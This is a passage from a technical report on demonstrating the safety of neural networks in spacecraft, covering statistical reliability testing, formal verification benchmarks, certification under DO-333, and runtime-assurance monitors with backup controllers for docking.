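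The last column comes from adding the chance of exactly one failure to the chance of none, which raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n. Before testing starts, the team must decide how many failures to allow. Suppose it plans 3,000 landings but extends the test to 4,744 if it sees one failure. A system that fails once in 1,000 landings on average would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. If the team retrains the model to remove the failure, it has a new model and must start counting again.

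### Repeated tests and rare conditions

The formula is valid only for independent trials, and simulated landings are often far from independent. Suppose a team runs 3,000 approaches by repeating each of 30 lighting conditions 100 times with slightly different sensor noise. If the lighting decides whether the network succeeds, the team has effectively run only 30 independent trials, and the limit is about 10% instead of 0.1%.

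A large test series with no failures may still include few tests of a rare condition. If only 30 of 3,000 independent approaches had the sun at a low angle, the upper limit on the failure probability for low-sun approaches is again about 10%. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for assessing learned components in automated driving, addresses this by estimating a separate failure probability for each situation. If the docking time is flexible, mission planners could use such estimates to avoid the least-tested conditions.

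### Failures per demand and failures per hour

A landing is a demand, meaning a single occasion on which the system has to work, so its failure probability is stated per landing. The cabin model is harder to classify. When it adjusts the air-cleaning equipment, it runs continuously, so a failure rate per hour makes sense. When it only warns the crew, the important measure is how likely it is to miss one of the few occasions when carbon dioxide starts to build up.

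A three-year mission of 26,000 hours without a failure would put an upper limit of about 1 in 8,700 on the hourly failure rate. If the air-cleaning equipment broke down only twice during the mission, there would be just two tests of the warning. To show that the model misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 breakdowns, the team would need about 3,000 different simulated ones.

Engineers can convert between failures per hour and failures per prediction if they know how often the software runs. If the model makes one prediction a minute, a target of 10⁻⁵ failures per hour allows about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ failures per prediction. However, successive predictions are not independent trials, because the cabin air hardly changes from one minute to the next.

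Test records also need to distinguish missed dangers from false alarms. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that records without this detail can lead even an assessor who tries to be cautious to dangerously optimistic conclusions. They also point out that a safe outcome after a car brakes does not prove that it needed to brake. Likewise, if the crew act on a carbon dioxide warning, engineers have to use a model of the cabin to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise.

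### The case against testing to one in a billion

Two teams concluded in 1993 that testing cannot show that a system meets the most demanding reliability targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing, so a tester with one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would still be 114 years.

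Butler and Finelli then examined two possible shortcuts. The first is a reliability growth model, which predicts how reliable a program will become from how much it improves as programmers remove faults. In one experiment, the share of inputs on which a program failed fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. They extended this trend and found that the programmers would need to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

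The second shortcut is to have three teams write the same program separately and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when researchers tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Showing that joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as showing that a single program meets the same failure rate.

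The time needed for testing depends heavily on the speed of the system. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate that the expected test time for the same target falls to 1.32 years. They warn that slow systems usually need longer for each test, and that flight controls receive ten or more inputs per second. Still, a function that a spacecraft uses once per mission is much easier to test than one that runs constantly.

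According to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), someone who has watched software run for t hours without a failure, and knows nothing else about it, should expect a 50% chance that it will run for another t hours without one. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another billion without one is about one in a million.

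A good record on earlier projects does not help much either. If a development method has succeeded on all n projects so far, the same reasoning gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that it will succeed on the next. After ten successes that is 92%, which is far too low for a function that must almost never fail.

Some engineers concluded from such arguments that certification should not use numbers for software at all. In 2011 the same two researchers rejected this view in a follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, because a disagreement about which practices make software safer is also a disagreement about how often it will fail. They also denied having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence a team can collect about it.

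### What earlier evidence can add

Engineers always know something about a spacecraft before they test it, and Bayesian inference can combine that earlier evidence with the test results. It starts from a prior, which is a distribution of belief about the failure probability before the tests. But an assessor rarely has grounds for a complete distribution, and when the tests produce few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior.

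Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the system fails less than once in 100,000 landings. The assessor then uses the least favourable distribution that fits this belief. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed a version for self-driving cars. Write ε for the engineering goal, θ for the prior confidence that the system meets it, and p for the looser limit that the assessor wants to show. After n clean trials, the assessor can claim at least this confidence that the limit holds:

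c = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The table solves this for 95% confidence, with an engineering goal 100 times stricter than the limit in each case.

| Prior confidence in the goal | Clean landings to show 1 in 1,000 | Clean running time to show 10⁻⁹ per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 755 | 86,000 years |
| 50% | 2,973 | 340,000 years |
| 10% | 5,191 | 590,000 years |

Strong prior evidence makes the landing target much easier to demonstrate by testing, but it does little for the target of one in a billion, where the original argument still holds. Testing for that target would be practical only if the assessor were already about 95% confident before the first test, and the tests would then add almost nothing. Littlewood and Strigini had reached the same conclusion.

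It may also be hard to establish 90% confidence in a learned model. In Zhao and colleagues' example, that confidence could come from simple backup systems that don't use machine learning and that engineers can verify in the usual ways. The 90% figure then describes the car with its backups and shouldn't be attributed to the neural network.

Failures and updates greatly increase the testing this method requires. Zhao and colleagues calculate that showing a fatality rate below 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ per mile after one fatal accident would take 3.88 billion miles, even with 90% prior confidence. Under a standard prior that treats all rates as equally likely, it would take 1.15 billion.

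They also considered a new version of a car whose predecessor had driven 69 million miles without a fatality, enough to show that it was as safe as a human driver. An assessor who is 99% sure that the new version is no worse needs about 19 million more miles, while one who is 80% sure needs 170 million, more than twice the original test. Mission teams therefore have a good reason not to retrain a working model for a small gain in accuracy.

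A long record of clean tests can lower confidence in a system if the assessor doubts that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, studied an assessor who suspects that successes and failures may come in streaks. The assessor's confidence grows with each clean test at first, but eventually falls because a very long clean record may mean that the tests were too easy or that the program judging them missed failures.

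Confidence does not decline in this way when the software might have no faults, though it can still level off. With 70% prior confidence that the software is perfect and 10% that its results come in streaks, confidence levels off at 87.5% under Salako and Zhao's formula, however many tests the software passes. Nobody expects a neural network to be perfect, so the decline applies to neural networks. The practical remedy is to vary the tests and check the judging program, since running more of the same tests cannot remove the doubt.

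### From a safety target to a model's accuracy

Before developers can test a model, they need to know how accurate it must be. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) shows how to calculate that accuracy from a system's safety target. Its example is a camera system that alerts pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The pilots are already looking for these signs, so a missed alert counts as a minor failure, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour.

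1. A fault tree, which is a diagram of how smaller failures combine to cause a larger one, allots the neural network 4 missed signs in 10,000 flights. An aircraft meets two signs per flight on average, so Pai halves this to 2 in 10,000 for each taxi operation.
2. The network examines 12 images in the time available to stop the aircraft. The system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of them, so it misses a sign when the network fails on 7 or more.
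3. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability m, independently of the other images, the chance of missing it altogether is:

   P(miss) = Σ C(12, i) × mⁱ × (1 − m)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12.
4. This probability reaches the limit of 2 in 10,000 when m is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives about 0.5 in 10,000.
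5. The test set must be large enough to distinguish 0.1 from 0.124. Pai allows a measurement error of 0.012, half the gap, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding it. A standard formula, ln(2/0.001)/(2 × 0.012²), gives 26,393 independent images.

On paper, a system can therefore miss only one sign in 20,000 even if its network is wrong on one image in ten. By the same calculation, a network that missed 2% of images would meet a target of one missed sign in a billion. Both results depend almost entirely on the images being independent, but successive images show the same sign in the same light. If glare makes the network miss one, it will probably miss the next. In the extreme case where it misses all 12 images or none, a 10% miss rate per image means a 10% miss rate per sign, which is 500 times the limit.

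Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent. He argues that developers may assume independence when they set the requirements but not when they verify them. That is reasonable as long as they also test whole approaches to a sign. By the 3/n rule, they would need 15,000 separate approaches without a missed sign to show that the system meets the limit of 2 in 10,000. Pai's calculation also leaves out false alarms, and he says this omission makes the current requirements too optimistic.

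### Simulation and the search for failures

Computers have made very long tests practical. If 1,000 computers each simulate a spacecraft at 1,000 times real speed, they can cover 3 billion hours in about four months. Littlewood and Strigini accept that this removes one obstacle, but what the tests can show is then limited by how far we can trust the test equipment and the program that decides whether each run succeeded.

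Suppose one real approach in 10,000 involves a reflection that the simulator cannot draw, and the network fails on half of these. Its real failure rate is then at least 1 in 20,000, even if it passes a billion simulated approaches.

Hardware-in-the-loop tests remove some of this doubt by connecting the simulator to the real flight computer, and sometimes to a real camera pointed at a screen or a model. They can reveal late outputs, faulty connections and differences in arithmetic that an ordinary simulation would miss. But the flight computer has to run at its normal speed, so one rig would need 125 days of continuous running to test 3,000 one-hour approaches. A project could use fast simulation for most of its tests and repeat a random sample on the rig to check that the results agree.

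Random tests find rare failures inefficiently, so engineers also search for them deliberately. In adaptive stress testing, a search program controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as sun angle, sensor noise and thruster errors, and learns from each run which ones bring the spacecraft closer to a collision. The program's score rises for a collision and falls for improbable disturbances, so it favours the most plausible failures. Engineers can then fix the fault, restrict the operating conditions or add the sequence of disturbances to their hazard analysis.

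The search does not measure how often the system will fail. If 200 of 10,000 searched approaches end in a collision, the real rate is not 2%, because the program was looking for collisions. Salako and Zhao stress that tests can measure reliability only if each case is as likely to appear in the test as in real use. The 3/n formula also does not apply when a search finds no collisions, since the search may have concentrated on the wrong conditions. For this reason, Littlewood and Strigini regard software stress testing mainly as a way to find faults.

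Importance sampling can recover a failure rate from a biased set of tests if the team knows how large the bias is. Suppose the sun is low in 1% of real approaches, but the team deliberately uses a low sun in half of its simulations. Each failure with a low sun then counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 of a failure. If 1,000 simulations produce ten failures, all with a low sun, the estimated rate is 10 × 0.02/1,000, or 1 in 5,000. An error in the 1% figure would cause a proportional error in this estimate. This weighting is usually impossible for tests chosen by an adaptive search, because the search changes its choices as it learns and its designers do not know how likely it was to try each sequence.

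### Tests on the flight computer

Rounding the weights to 256 values usually changes a neuron's result by far less than the worst case of almost 4. If the rounding errors are independent and the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the typical change for a neuron with 1,000 inputs is about 0.04. Rounding may affect dark images more. If engineers also store each pixel's brightness in 256 steps, an image that uses only 5% of the brightness range has about 13 steps for distinguishing the station from the background.

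A team can check this change without labelled images, since the original network serves as the reference. For the docking network, the team could require the original to estimate range to within 1.8% and the flight version to differ from the original by no more than 0.2% of the true range, which would keep the flight version's error within the 2% limit. If the two versions agree this closely on 30,000 independent images, larger differences should occur on fewer than 1 in 10,000 images of the same kind. The test images should include many dark ones.

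When radiation flips a bit in a stored weight, the effect depends on which bit it is and how the computer stores the number. The table shows what happens to a weight of 0.5.

| Storage format | Bit that flips | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | Lowest | 0.50000006 |
| 32-bit floating point | Sign | −0.5 |
| 32-bit floating point | Highest bit of the exponent | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| 8-bit integer, in steps of 1/128 | Lowest | 0.508 |
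| 8-bit integer, in steps of 1/128 | Highest | −0.5 |

A weight of 1.7 × 10³⁸ would overwhelm every other input to its neuron. If the result is negative, a ReLU neuron returns zero and the damage may go unnoticed, but if it is positive, the enormous value passes to the next layer. The 8-bit version cannot change by more than 1, so rounding limits the harm from radiation, though it also makes the network slightly less accurate.

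To measure how a bit flip affects a whole network, engineers flip one bit in a copy of the weights, run the test images, restore the bit and repeat. A network with a million 32-bit weights has 32 million bits, so they would normally test a random sample of them. If 3,000 random flips cause no dangerous output, fewer than 1 in 1,000 flips should be dangerous on images like those tested. About 94 of the 3,000 would hit the highest exponent bit, so an unprotected 32-bit network might well fail this test.

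This method covers only the stored weights, but radiation can also disturb the processor during a calculation. Engineers can test for that by placing the computer in a particle beam while it runs. They should also flip bits partway through a simulated approach with the memory checks running, because a checksum that detects the error after a minute is too late if the spacecraft has already fired its thrusters.

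## What mathematical proof can show about a neural network

A test checks a network on one input at a time. Formal verification uses mathematics to check a whole set of inputs at once, including those that nobody will ever test. The property to prove has this form:

for every x in X, f(x) is in Y

Here f is the network, X is a set of inputs and Y is a set of acceptable outputs. For the docking network, X could contain every copy of one image in which each pixel's brightness differs from the original by at most one step. Y could contain every range estimate within 2% of the correct one. Even a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels has about 3¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ such copies, far too many to test. If the proof succeeds, the network's estimate is within 2% for all of them, so there is no need to estimate a failure rate for these copies.

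A verification program, or verifier, may prove the property, find a counterexample (an input in X whose output lies outside Y), or stop without an answer because it has run out of time or its calculations are too imprecise. In the last case, the property may still be true.

### Bounds, relaxations and splits

A network with two inputs and two neurons is enough to show how verifiers work:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), with x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1

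Suppose y must not exceed 1.5. At least one of the two neurons always gives zero, and the other gives the difference between the inputs, so y is never more than 1 and the network meets the requirement.

The simplest method, interval bounds, carries a lower and an upper limit through each layer. The smallest possible value of x₁ − x₂ is 0 − 1 = −1 and the largest is 1 − 0 = 1, and the same limits apply to x₂ − x₁. ReLU turns each range into 0 to 1, and adding them puts y between 0 and 2. This upper limit is valid but too loose to prove the requirement, because the two neurons cannot both reach 1 on the same input and the method does not account for this.

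Linear relaxation keeps track of that connection by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines. If a neuron's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

With l = −1 and u = 1, the right-hand side is (z + 1)/2. Adding the limits for the two neurons gives:

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel out, leaving the true maximum, which proves the requirement.

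The straight line fits poorly when z is near zero. Another requirement, that y must not exceed x₁ + x₂, holds for every input in the range, but the relaxation cannot prove it. When both inputs are 0, y is also 0, yet the relaxation allows any value up to 1.

The verifier solves this problem by splitting the inputs into two cases, x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ < x₂. When x₁ ≥ x₂, one neuron passes on its input unchanged and the other gives zero, so y is exactly x₁ − x₂, which cannot exceed x₁ + x₂. The same argument covers the other case with the inputs swapped. Splitting also lowers the maximum given by interval bounds to 1 in both cases.

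| Method | Upper limit on y | Proves y ≤ 1.5 | Proves y ≤ x₁ + x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 2 | No | No |
| Interval bounds after splitting | 1 | Yes | No |
| Linear relaxation | 1 | Yes | No |
| Linear relaxation after splitting | 1 | Yes | Yes |

Each split can double the number of cases, so a verifier might have to check every on/off pattern of the neurons. Verifiers avoid most of this work by calculating bounds first. They then split only on neurons whose input could be either positive or negative, and drop every case in which the bounds already prove the property. But the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

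### What verifiers can settle

The classic test case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and only five inputs. In 2017 Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, an early verifier, and used it to check ten properties of these networks. Some checks took seconds, others took days, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three verifiers each settled all 186 combinations of these networks and properties, within the limit of 116 seconds each. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47.

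The competition's main track had 24 benchmarks, up from 16 in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with splitting and runs on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The table shows the best result on six of the benchmarks.

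| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Time limit per problem | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | About 350 s on average | 62 of 62 |
| Indoor objects seen by a moving camera | 466,000 to 7.4 million | About 210 s on average | 99 of 100 |
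| CIFAR-100, small photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet, larger photographs | 3.6 million | 100 s | 178 of 200 |

The small sentence classifiers, which make up nearly a third of the problems, inflate the overall figure of 94%. Without them, it falls to 91%, which is still impressive for networks with up to millions of parameters.

A more serious limitation is that each proof covers only a small set of inputs. In the moving-camera benchmark, the camera shifts by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by angles such as 0.00025 degrees. If the docking network needed sets this small, covering the approach from 200 to 10 metres would take 9.5 million proofs for just one sun angle and one station attitude.

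Proofs also become harder to obtain as the permitted changes grow. For one benchmark, researchers trained networks on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 data set in a way that makes verification easier. One network classifies 83.5% of test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove that it remains correct on only 66% of them when every pixel may change by up to 2/255 of full brightness. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the corresponding figures are 57% and 35%. Sun glare can easily change a pixel by more than 8/255.

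### Proofs about a moving spacecraft

A network that steers a spacecraft affects its own later inputs, so checking one output at a time is not enough. Reachability analysis follows every state the spacecraft could be in. It starts from a set of positions and speeds, bounds the commands the network could give for that set, and uses the equations of motion to find a new set that contains every possible state one control step later. It then repeats the calculation from the new set. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the spacecraft is safe for the whole period analyzed.

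Small overestimates accumulate from step to step. For example, a spacecraft might approach at between 0.1 and 0.3 m/s, with a network that brakes harder at higher speeds. If one second of braking reduces the lowest speed by 0.01 m/s and the highest by 0.02 m/s, the true range becomes 0.09 to 0.28 m/s, and its width shrinks from 0.20 to 0.19 m/s. A calculation that treats speed and braking as independent has to allow for the slowest spacecraft braking hardest and the fastest braking least, so it gives a range of 0.08 to 0.29 m/s, which is 0.21 m/s wide. If a calculated range grew by 10% at each step, it would be 45 times as wide after 40 steps. Better tools reduce the error by recording how the commands depend on the state, but they can't remove all of it.

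Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compared four such tools on 12 benchmarks, two of which concern spacecraft control.

| Benchmark | Hidden layers of the network | Starting conditions | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude control | 3 of 64 neurons | Six quantities, each within a range of 0.01 | 3 s, 30 steps | Proved by CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach in 3 to 7 s |
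| Quadrotor (a small four-rotor aircraft) | 3 of 64 neurons | Position and velocity within 0.4 of zero on each axis | 5 s, 50 steps | Proved by CORA in 33 s and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes |
| Docking in two dimensions | 2 of 256 neurons | 70 to 106 m away on each axis, at up to 0.28 m/s on each | 40 s, 40 steps | Unsolved |

In the attitude benchmark, the network turns a rigid body and must keep it out of a particular combination of orientations and rotation rates. Sasaki and colleagues give contradictory results for the fourth tool, immrax, listing a violation in their table but describing a proof in the text.

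The docking network must keep a 12-kilogram spacecraft below a speed limit that falls as it approaches its target:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance

Simulations suggest that the network stays within this limit, but none of the tools could prove it. The set CORA calculated grew out of control. The JuliaReach team found a proof only after halving the permitted starting speed on each axis, which left a quarter of the original combinations of velocities.

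Sasaki and colleagues blame the curved shape of the speed limit, since the equations of motion and the network are relatively simple. The starting conditions also leave very little margin for overestimates. At the nearest corner of the starting area, the limit is 0.403 m/s, and a spacecraft moving at 0.28 m/s along both axes has a total speed of 0.396 m/s. Halving the starting speeds increases that margin from 0.007 to 0.205 m/s.

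None of the controllers in the comparison has more than 1,000 neurons, and the set of solved problems barely changed between 2025 and 2026. Reachability analysis is therefore well behind the verification of networks in isolation. The docking benchmark is also easier than a real docking because its network receives the exact position and velocity instead of a camera image.

### What a proof leaves out

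Engineers can recognise a docking port in shadow, in glare or partly hidden behind an antenna, but they cannot describe the set of all such images in terms of pixel values. They can therefore prove only that the network's answer stays correct when a particular image changes slightly. A person or another instrument has to supply the correct answer for that image.

One way around this is to prove something about an image generator and a network together. In a benchmark described by Ladner and colleagues, a generator draws a vehicle at a chosen distance, with four other numbers controlling the surroundings, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier can treat the two as a single network with five inputs and check whether the estimate matches the chosen distance. The best tools settled 20 of 21 such problems, with 8 proofs and 12 counterexamples. A similar proof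 for docking would cover far more varied images than a proof about tiny pixel changes, but it would cover only images the generator can draw, so it would not account for differences between synthetic and real images.

Requirements are easier to express for networks that work with a few measured quantities. The benchmark on aircraft parts includes checks that an estimate moves in the expected direction when an input changes. Engineers could likewise require that the cabin model's carbon dioxide forecast never falls when the measured concentration rises and the other inputs stay the same.

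The value of a closed-loop proof also depends on how accurate its equations of motion are. The docking benchmark uses a simplified model of how two nearby spacecraft move in orbit. Engineers can allow for errors in such a model by adding a disturbance of limited size, as the benchmark for a steered vehicle does, but they have to justify that limit with measurements. The result can also depend on how the model treats timing. In one benchmark, a network balances a pendulum and updates its command every 0.05 seconds. Three tools proved that it meets its requirement, but immrax, which models the network as responding continuously, found a violation. Both results can be correct because they describe different systems.

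Computer arithmetic causes further differences, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers while a flight computer rounds after each operation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer adds first and 1 if it subtracts first. Two computers can therefore get slightly different outputs from the same network. The competition organisers ran every reported counterexample on one fixed version of the software. If the output fell short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, they gave the verifier full points but did not let the counterexample overturn another tool's proof. PyRAT's developers say the tool, which came third, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

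A proof covers only the inputs in the chosen set. A proof for images with every lamp working does not apply when a lamp fails, however good the verifier. It also does not apply after radiation has changed a weight, because the spacecraft is then running a different network.

### Credit for proofs under DO-333

Aviation already accepts proofs as evidence for conventional software. RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), known as DO-333, sets out which objectives change when developers use formal methods. A proof can support a few objectives or serve as the main evidence for many of them.

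This credit comes with conditions. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), a presentation given seven months before the supplement was published, explains that some testing is always necessary. The mathematical model must be conservative, so that any property proved for the model also holds for the real software. If developers use any tests to show that the compiled program meets its requirements, they still need conventional structural coverage, which is uninformative for a neural network.

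The DO-333 supplement has been hard to apply even to conventional software. NASA commissioned *DO-333 Case Studies* from Boeing and Rockwell Collins in 2012 because it expected developers to need further guidance. In 2020, FAS's *FTP1037 Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* was still explaining how to claim credit for compiled code. The trade magazine Military Embedded Systems calls the lack of agreement on how to apply DO-333 a major obstacle to its use.

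RTCA published DO-333 six years before Reluplex appeared, so the credit that DO-333 allows for formal proofs applies only partly to neural networks. The inference code is conventional software, and developers could prove, for example, that it never reads outside its memory. A proof about the whole network could replace some tests of a high-level requirement if engineers can state that requirement as an input set and an output set. It would not help meet the objectives for low-level requirements, because the network's parameters have no such requirements.

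Because the model must be conservative, a proof that covers only the original network in exact arithmetic is not enough. Developers would have to verify the rounded version that flies, including its arithmetic errors, or divide the permitted error between the original network and the rounding and prove that each stays within its share. Tests on the flight computer divide the error in the same way, but they check each part on a sample of images.

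They would also have to qualify the verifier under DO-330 or check its answers, and verifiers make mistakes. In the 2026 competition, NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, and the runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant, so despite its good results, it lacks the development records that qualification normally requires.

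Counterexamples are easy to check by running the network on them, but a claim that none exists is much harder to check. Ladner and colleagues hope the competition will eventually require verifiers to output their proofs. A small, separate program could then check each step, and developers could concentrate on qualifying that program instead of the much larger verifier.

### Whether proof could replace the safety cage

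A safety cage is a set of monitors, rules and backup functions that block or replace a learned model's output before it causes harm. In its *Machine learning handbook*, ECSS considers cages necessary for now, but predicts that new methods will allow AI functions to operate without them and rely fully on formal verification. It advises projects to compare cages with formal verification, since neither is simpler by default. It also recommends backing up proofs with sampled tests.

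Recent progress lends this prediction some support. The handbook warns that verification is difficult even for shallow networks and can take more computing power than training. The 2026 competition results suggest that this is now too pessimistic for many networks on their own. Developers can also make networks easier to verify. In one of Sasaki and colleagues' benchmarks, where a network steers a robot around an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller with standard training and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of possible states.

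The prediction is most plausible for small controllers with a few measured inputs, such as the attitude controller. A proof covering all of that controller's working conditions could make some checks on its commands unnecessary. Such a proof would have to cover a much larger set of starting conditions than the benchmark does, and an entire manoeuvre instead of three seconds. The spacecraft would still need protection against failed sensors and radiation damage.

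The prediction is much harder to believe for camera networks. Faster computers and better algorithms will let proofs cover larger sets of inputs, but engineers will still lack a definition of a docking port that a proof could use. An independent laser sensor can detect a wrong range estimate caused by glare, a failed lamp or a damaged weight, and engineers do not have to describe the faulty image in advance. They may get more from formal methods by applying them to the cage, since its rules are usually short and use quantities that they can define.

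## Monitors and backup systems that limit what a learned model can do

Runtime assurance is a kind of safety cage that enforces simple rules during the mission, such as never approaching a station too fast to stop. A learned model controls the spacecraft while its commands are safe, and a simpler system takes over when they are not.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that the monitor does not depend on how the model works. Engineers therefore don't have to verify the monitor again after retraining the model, and a more complex model doesn't make the monitor harder to verify. The paper also cautions that runtime assurance should add to confidence in a model, not replace it.

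### How the backup takes over

The basic design is the Simplex architecture, which Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, a paper on their company's own AI system, credit to work by Sha in 2001. It combines an unproved main controller with a verified monitor and a verified backup controller. On a spacecraft, each control cycle runs like this:

1. Sensors measure the spacecraft's position and velocity.
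2. The learned model calculates a command for the thrusters.
3. The monitor predicts where that command would take the spacecraft by the next cycle.
4. If the backup could still keep the spacecraft safe from there, the model's command goes to the thrusters. Otherwise, the backup's command goes instead.
5. After a takeover, the model regains control once the spacecraft meets a release condition.

The monitor has to act before the spacecraft breaks a rule, because by then it may be too late. Suppose a spacecraft must stay at least 10 metres from its target and can brake at 0.08 m/s². At 11 metres and 1 m/s it has broken no rule, but it needs 6.25 metres to stop. The safe region therefore depends on both speed and distance:

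v ≤ √(2ad)

Here v is the approach speed, a is the braking acceleration, and d is the distance left before the limit. With 1 metre left, the highest safe speed is 0.4 m/s.

Engineers can sometimes work out the safe region before flight and store it as a formula. For complicated systems, the monitor can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre in every cycle and check that it ends safely. Hobbs and colleagues note that simulation handles changing surroundings better, but needs more onboard computing power and becomes less accurate the further ahead it predicts.

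### A speed limit for docking

In their study of monitors, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, used the same docking speed limit that reachability tools could not prove for a neural network. Rearranged, it gives a safety margin h:

h = 0.2 + 0.002054d − v

Here d is the distance to the target in metres and v is the spacecraft's speed in metres per second. The first number is the highest docking speed allowed. The second is twice the rate at which the target moves around its orbit, in radians per second. The spacecraft is within the limit when h is zero or more, so the switching condition is:

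- use the network's command if h would still be at least 0 after the next step
- otherwise, use the backup's command

Suppose the 12-kilogram spacecraft is 100 metres away and approaching at 0.38 m/s, which is safe because its limit is 0.405 m/s. The network commands a full 1 newton of thrust towards the target, which would add 0.083 m/s in one second. The monitor predicts a speed of 0.463 m/s, calculates that h would be about −0.06, and switches to the backup controller, which brakes instead.

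The backup can easily keep the spacecraft within this limit. At 0.4 m/s, the limit falls by about 0.0008 m/s every second, while full braking reduces the speed about 100 times as fast. Orbital motion adds only small accelerations at this distance. Hobbs and colleagues recommend switching to the backup slightly early, when h falls to a small positive number instead of zero.

An alternative to switching is a filter that makes the smallest change needed to the model's command. In the example, it could allow a gentle acceleration of about 0.02 m/s² instead of braking. This makes the motion smoother, but the filter must solve an optimisation problem in every cycle. For *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021), Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues built versions of both for three-dimensional docking. *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning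 and Run Time Assurance* (2024) reports that most such algorithms ran in well under a second on both commercial and radiation-tolerant processors, so computing power need not be an obstacle.

### Results in simulation and on hardware

Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 controllers by reinforcement learning to see how networks learn with a monitor already in place. The table shows average docking success for one training algorithm and one kind of Simplex monitor, with ten networks per row.

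| Docking task | Penalty for takeovers during training | Success with the monitor | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

In two dimensions, some of the networks had come to rely on the monitor to control their speed. If the monitor failed in flight, such a network would be much more dangerous than engineers would expect from its record. Networks trained without a monitor, but with a penalty for breaking the limits, were consistently among the best. ECSS similarly suggests adding a penalty to the loss function when a model's output gets close to the cage's limits. Engineers should also test the network in simulation with the monitor off before they count the network and monitor as separate layers of protection.

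Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, tested a filter on small four-rotor aircraft that imitated spacecraft in a laboratory. In one experiment, they replaced the network with a conventional controller designed to steer towards a collision. When the filter used simulated positions, it kept the simulated spacecraft 10 metres from its target, but the real aircraft followed the simulation imperfectly and came closer than the limit allowed.

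The researchers then gave the filter the aircraft's measured position, and this time both the simulated and the real craft crossed the limit before settling near it. The 10-metre limit was the sum of the two spacecraft's radii, with no margin for error, so any crossing would have counted as contact. The test was harsh in one respect, because a position error of 1.5 centimetres in the laboratory represented a metre in space. But it shows that a filter's safety depends on the accuracy of its position measurements and the size of its margins.

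Dunlap and colleagues suggest using filters designed to withstand disturbances. Abate, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Nondeterministic Assumptions*, built one that allows for unwanted turning forces on a spacecraft. A simpler remedy is to move the limit outwards, but this causes more takeovers.

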